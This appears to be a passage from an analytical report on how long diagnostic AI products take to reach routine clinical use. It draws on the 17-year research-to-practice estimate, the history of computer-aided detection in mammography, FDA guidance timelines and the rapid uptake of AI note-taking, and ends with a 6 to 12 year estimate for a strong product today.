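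Prices at contract renewal would be the best measure of whether accuracy is losing its value. If hospitals paid much less than before for products with several equally accurate rivals, but about the same for those with strong trial evidence or a guarantee against errors, vendors would know that buyers still value evidence and guarantees. Hospitals rarely publish these prices, so researchers would probably have to get them from purchasing groups or public tenders.

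## How long does it take to get from proof to routine use?

A diagnostic product that clearly outperforms doctors today would probably need 6 to 12 years to reach half of the American patients it could help, if it ever did. That range is based on earlier products, since hardly any modern diagnostic AI has gone from a first strong result to routine use. Health policy writers more often quote 17 years, but that figure is a weak guide to any one product.

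### Where the 17 years comes from

In 2000, Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, looked at nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and cholesterol screening, each of which had a landmark trial behind it. For each one, they divided the share of patients who were getting it by the number of years since the trial. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year:

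years from trial to half of patients = 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6

Journals take a little over a year to review and print a paper, which brings the total to about 17 years. A year after the paper behind this estimate appeared, the National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cited it for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years", and the number has circulated ever since.

Adoption times varied widely around the average. Drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack had reached 20% of patients 18 years after their trial, so at that pace they would have needed 45 years to reach half. Cholesterol screening had reached 65% in 11 years, so at a steady pace it would have passed half in under nine. The method assumes that nobody used a procedure before its trial and that use then grew by the same amount each year, but new products often spread slowly at first and faster later.

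*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Of the three papers that estimated a delay of 17 years, only Balas and Boren's followed research into practice. One of the others traced chains of citations in the care of newborns, and the other measured the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues think Balas and Boren's figure should be 17 to 23 years, because evidence can take up to 13 years to reach reviews and textbooks and Balas and Boren allowed only about six. That correction seems mistaken, because Balas and Boren calculated the length of the last stage by subtracting the textbook delay from 15.6 years. A longer textbook delay would shorten the last stage and leave the total unchanged.

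The bigger problem for a diagnostic vendor is that Balas and Boren measured the delay from a landmark clinical trial. Most diagnostic AI starts with a good score on stored cases, which may come years before any such trial.

A treatment can also spread quickly before anyone has shown that it works. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications of heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked. Something similar has happened with diagnostic software.

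### The rise of computer-aided detection in mammography

R2 Technology, a Californian company, applied to the FDA in December 1997 to sell ImageChecker. The agency approved it on 26 June 1998, just over six months later, according to the device database beudamed. ImageChecker scanned mammogram film with a laser and marked suspicious areas on a screen. The radiologist read the film first, then looked at the marks and rechecked those areas.

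The FDA (1998) reported that radiologists detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the software, up from about 80 without it. The company's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The agency estimated that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in about half of the cancers they missed, so prompting them to look again seemed a sensible remedy.

Few clinics bought the software until Congress required Medicare to cover it. A 2010 review led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, described in Health Imaging's *AIM*, found that manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical and lobbied for it. Members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to examine the evidence.

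The law passed in 2000 and payment began in 2001. By 2003 the fee was $19.13 per mammogram, with $3.31 for the radiologist's work and the rest for equipment and other costs, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The $7 that Mousa reports may be a later rate.

Clinics used computer-aided detection software on 4.8% of older Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 and 26.9% in 2003. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports use of 39% in 2004 and 74% in 2008, based on Medicare claims that cover a slightly different group. If use grew steadily from 2004 to 2008, it passed 50% in 2005, seven years after approval and about four years after payment began. From 2001 to 2008, use grew by roughly 10 percentage points a year, three times the average that Balas and Boren found for procedures with landmark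 trials.

### What the large studies found

The first large study of the software in ordinary practice appeared in 2007, when clinics were already using it on most Medicare screening mammograms. Fenton's team used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. The records covered 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002 and showed which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time.

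A second team, led by the radiologist Constance Lehman, published a larger study in 2015 of 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. It compared 495,818 readings made with the software to 129,807 made without it.

| Result | Seven clinics, before the software | Same clinics, after | Larger study, without the software | Larger study, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
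| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

After the seven clinics began using the software, radiologists called back about 310 more women for every 10,000 screened, and doctors did about 29 more biopsies and found an average of 0.5 more cancers. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer.

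The American College of Radiology (2007) objected to the 2007 study. It said that accuracy had fallen because of extra false alarms, and that radiologists had not found fewer cancers. It added that newer versions of the software might do better, and that the study's design could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without it. The first point was correct, and the second was reasonable at the time.

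Lehman's study largely answered the second. It covered later years and digital images, and its results hardly changed when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Among 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it as without it. From a sensitivity of 87%, that would be a fall to about 78%. But the confidence interval ranged from a much larger fall to almost none, and use of the software was not randomized, so the women may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

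The software may still have helped. In an editorial that Health Imaging summarises, the epidemiologist Karla Kerlikowske used pooled results to estimate that it would find 50 more cancers among 100,000 women, but also cause 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. At the detection rates in the table, 50 more cancers would be an increase of about 12%, similar to the gain the FDA reported at approval. But neither large study found an increase close to that size.

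Reader studies use test sets rich in cancers, and they usually recruit radiologists who have experience reading both with and without computer help. In RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening*, Lehman gives the choice of radiologists as another reason the studies' results may not carry over to clinics.

### How the payment ended

By the time Lehman's results appeared, the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying for it separately in 2018, 20 years after approval and 11 years after the first large study.

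The American Medical Association merged the codes for mammography and the software in its 2017 code set because radiologists by then typically used the two together, according to CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016). The evidence against the software may therefore not have been the main reason its separate fee disappeared. A product can stay in use after studies show that it doesn't work, because a clinic that already owns the software has little reason to switch it off.

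American experts on breast screening still cite this history when they discuss AI. According to UCLA Health, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee argued in 2022 that Medicare should tie payment to better outcomes for patients instead of better scores in artificial tests. Elmore, who now helps lead PRISM, a trial of AI in mammography, warned in a comment on Topol's newsletter that adopting AI before rigorous evaluation risks repeating the mistakes of that period. Vendors with much better products now have to satisfy people who remember that similar claims were made for a bad product.

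### Five transitions compared

The next table compares the older software with three newer products and an eye doctor's annual exam for people with diabetes, which involves no AI. A test counts as widely used once it reaches half of eligible patients, the threshold Balas and Boren chose.

| Test | First strong result | Permission to sell | Evidence on patients' care or health | Guideline or payment | Half of eligible patients | Years from first result |
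|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older mammography software, US | By 1997 | 1998 | None showing a benefit | Medicare payment, 2001 | About 2005 | 8 |
| Heartflow's FFRCT, US | 2014 | 2014 | Fewer unnecessary catheter examinations, 2023 | Medicare price, 2018; guideline, 2021 | Not shown | 12 so far |
| Autonomous eye exam (IDx-DR), US | 2018 | 2018 | More young patients examined, 2024; nothing on eyesight | Permanent billing code, 2021 | Not reached | 8 so far |
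| AI-supported mammography as in MASAI, Sweden | By 2021 | By 2021 | Interval cancers within the trial's margin, 2026; nothing on deaths | Regions decide for themselves | Not shown, though many regions have started | At least 5 so far |
| Eye doctor's exam for diabetes, US | 1981 | Not needed | Early treatment improved outcomes, 1981 | Guideline, 1988 | Not reached by 1997, when use was 38% | More than 16 |

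The three American software products each waited about three years between permission to sell and a Medicare payment or permanent code, which is shorter than the typical wait. MedTech Dive describes a study of 64 new devices and diagnostics that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019 through De Novo or premarket approval. By the end of 2022, only 44% had even nominal coverage. The median wait was 5.7 years, and the shortest was 91 days. Products with the strongest kind of trial evidence at authorisation did not gain coverage measurably sooner than the rest. Josh Makower, one of the researchers, campaigns for faster coverage.

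Good evidence about what these products did for patients took longer to arrive than payment. The first large study of the older mammography software and Heartflow's PRECISE trial each came nine years after the product was approved. Doctors had been using both products for years by then.

Payment led to wide use in only one of the three American cases, mammography software. Mammography clinics already had the patients, images and radiologists, so the software added a step to existing work. The autonomous eye exam, which requires a clinic to buy a camera and take on a new task, remains rare nearly six years after it got a permanent billing code.

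The two eye exams also suggest that distrust of AI is not the main reason for slow adoption. A 1981 trial supported eye exams by doctors, but 16 years later most people with diabetes still weren't getting one every year.

### Which delays could better AI shorten?

The time a product needs can be split into work that AI can speed up and waiting that it cannot:

total time = work AI can speed up ÷ speed-up + everything else

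Suppose a product needs three years for building, paperwork and testing on stored cases, and seven years for everything else. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Even if the first part took no time, the total would be seven years.

AI can already help with much of the first part. A foundation model lets a vendor add a finding without starting again, software can read 100,000 stored scans far faster than a team of radiologists, and a language model can draft much of an FDA application. Reader studies are harder to speed up because they use radiologists' time. The FDA's review is a small part of the total, and took six months for ImageChecker in 1998.

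Better AI could shorten some parts of a trial but not others. MASAI took 57 months from the first woman's screening to the main result: 20 to enrol the women, 24 to wait for interval cancers in the last of them, and 13 to analyse and publish the results. Better AI could speed up analysis and publication, and a larger benefit could shorten enrolment because the trial would need fewer women. Detecting a 12% fall in interval cancers would take almost 1.2 million women, but detecting a 50% fall would take only about 54,000. At MASAI's pace, researchers could enrol that many in ten months. If they also published within a month of the last follow-up, the trial would take 35 months. The wait for interval cancers would still take 24 of those months, because it depends on the time between screenings and not on the quality of the software.

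The wait is much shorter for some diseases. A trial of stroke software could measure patients' recovery within months, so a vendor of emergency software can get evidence of clinical utility sooner than a vendor of screening software.

Medicare proposes its prices each July and applies them the following January. A vendor whose evidence is ready in August may miss that year's rule and wait about 17 months for a new price. Hospitals also set budgets once a year, and many already have contracts with other vendors. Doctors need time as well. In the study of clot-detection software, radiologists rejected far fewer of its positive findings in the second year than in the first, though it is unclear whether they were right to accept more of them.

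Governments can shorten some of these delays if they want to badly enough. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a COVID vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and notes that people can achieve extraordinary things in an extreme crisis. A slightly late cancer diagnosis harms individuals but rarely creates that kind of political pressure.

### The FDA's pace

Rule-making is one of the delays that AI is least able to shorten. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. It issued final guidance on one important part of the subject, predetermined change control plans, in December 2024, between five and six years after the discussion paper. Draft guidance on AI devices more generally followed in January 2025.

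Generative AI devices are just starting the same process. The FDA published its discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. If the agency moves at the earlier pace, final guidance will arrive in 2031 or 2032. Covington says only that formal policy could be months or years away.

Staff could use AI to sort the 500-plus comments in an afternoon. They would still have to decide how much risk to accept, get lawyers and other officials to agree, and then give vendors and doctors time to respond to a draft. Some changes also require Congress to act.

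But vendors do not have to wait for the guidance. Covington notes that the FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, several years before it had explicit authority from Congress or had published formal guidance. A company with enough money and patience can negotiate its own terms and set a precedent. Smaller companies may prefer to wait until they know what the agency will require.

### Why AI note-taking spread so fast

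AI note-taking software, or an ambient scribe, listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Stanford HAI calls it the most broadly adopted kind of clinical AI in 2025 and reports that 63% of hospitals using Epic's record system had adopted it. Abridge, a leading vendor, grew from about 100 health systems to more than 150, including Kaiser Permanente, with its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

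The evidence behind this growth was mostly about doctors' time:

| Health system | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | 83% less effort in writing notes |
| MaineHealth | 23% less time on notes; doctors used the tool in 70% of visits |
| Northwestern Medicine | 24% less time on documentation and 11.3 more patients a month for frequent users |
| Stanford Health Care | About 20 minutes saved per half day of clinic, in a study of 48 doctors |

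These figures vary a good deal, and several come from the health systems' own reports. Doctors who often choose to use a tool may also differ from those who don't, so the software may not account for all the extra patients at Northwestern. Hospitals bought the software despite these uncertainties. Northwestern reported a 112% return on investment, and managers can check whether doctors finish their notes sooner without waiting years for patients' outcomes.

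Note-taking software avoided most of the hurdles that delay diagnostic products. Software that only drafts a record generally falls outside the medical device rules, so vendors needed no FDA clearance. They needed no billing code either, because the hospital that paid for the software also kept the income from extra visits. Mistakes such as a wrong dose can still hurt patients, but the doctor reads the draft soon after the conversation and has a fair chance of noticing them. A radiologist may not have a fair chance of noticing a tumour that diagnostic software missed.

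Diagnostic vendors can copy part of this with products that save time, such as Harrison.ai's draft radiology reports, though these would still need clearance.

### How long for a product with a strong lead today?

The following estimate is for an American product used under a doctor's supervision. It assumes the product beats specialists on patients like those its buyers see, at a threshold the researchers fixed in advance, but that the vendor has not yet applied to the FDA and will need insurers to pay for it.

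| Stage | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final testing and FDA clearance | 1 year | 2 years | ImageChecker's review took six months, and the vendor must finish its tests first |
| Broad insurance payment | 2 years | 6 years | Most of Medicare's contractors covered Heartflow's plaque analysis after two years; the median wait among the 64 new technologies was 5.7 |
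| Spread to half of eligible patients | 3 years | 4 years | The older mammography software took about four, and vendors can now deliver software over a network |
| Total | 6 years | 12 years | |

The range covers only products that succeed. More than half of the 64 technologies still had no coverage at the end of 2022, and IDx-DR has had a billing code for years without being widely used, so a vendor can't count on reaching routine use in 12 years.

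If insurers required a trial of patients' outcomes before considering payment, and the trial took three to five years, the total would rise to 9 to 17 years. The trial would add less time if the vendor started it before clearance and insurers agreed to pay for the product in the meantime. If the product saved hospitals more than it cost, they might buy it without waiting for insurers to decide on payment, and the total would fall to 4 to 6 years.

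A new law could also shorten the wait for payment, as one did for older mammography software, though Congress would again risk funding a tool that later evidence doesn't support. The estimate does not apply to a chatbot that patients use on their own, which needs none of these payments and may not need clearance.

A vendor can start selling long before its product reaches half of patients. Under these assumptions, sales could begin in one or two years, but the vendor would then have to survive for another two to six years on what hospitals would pay from their own budgets.
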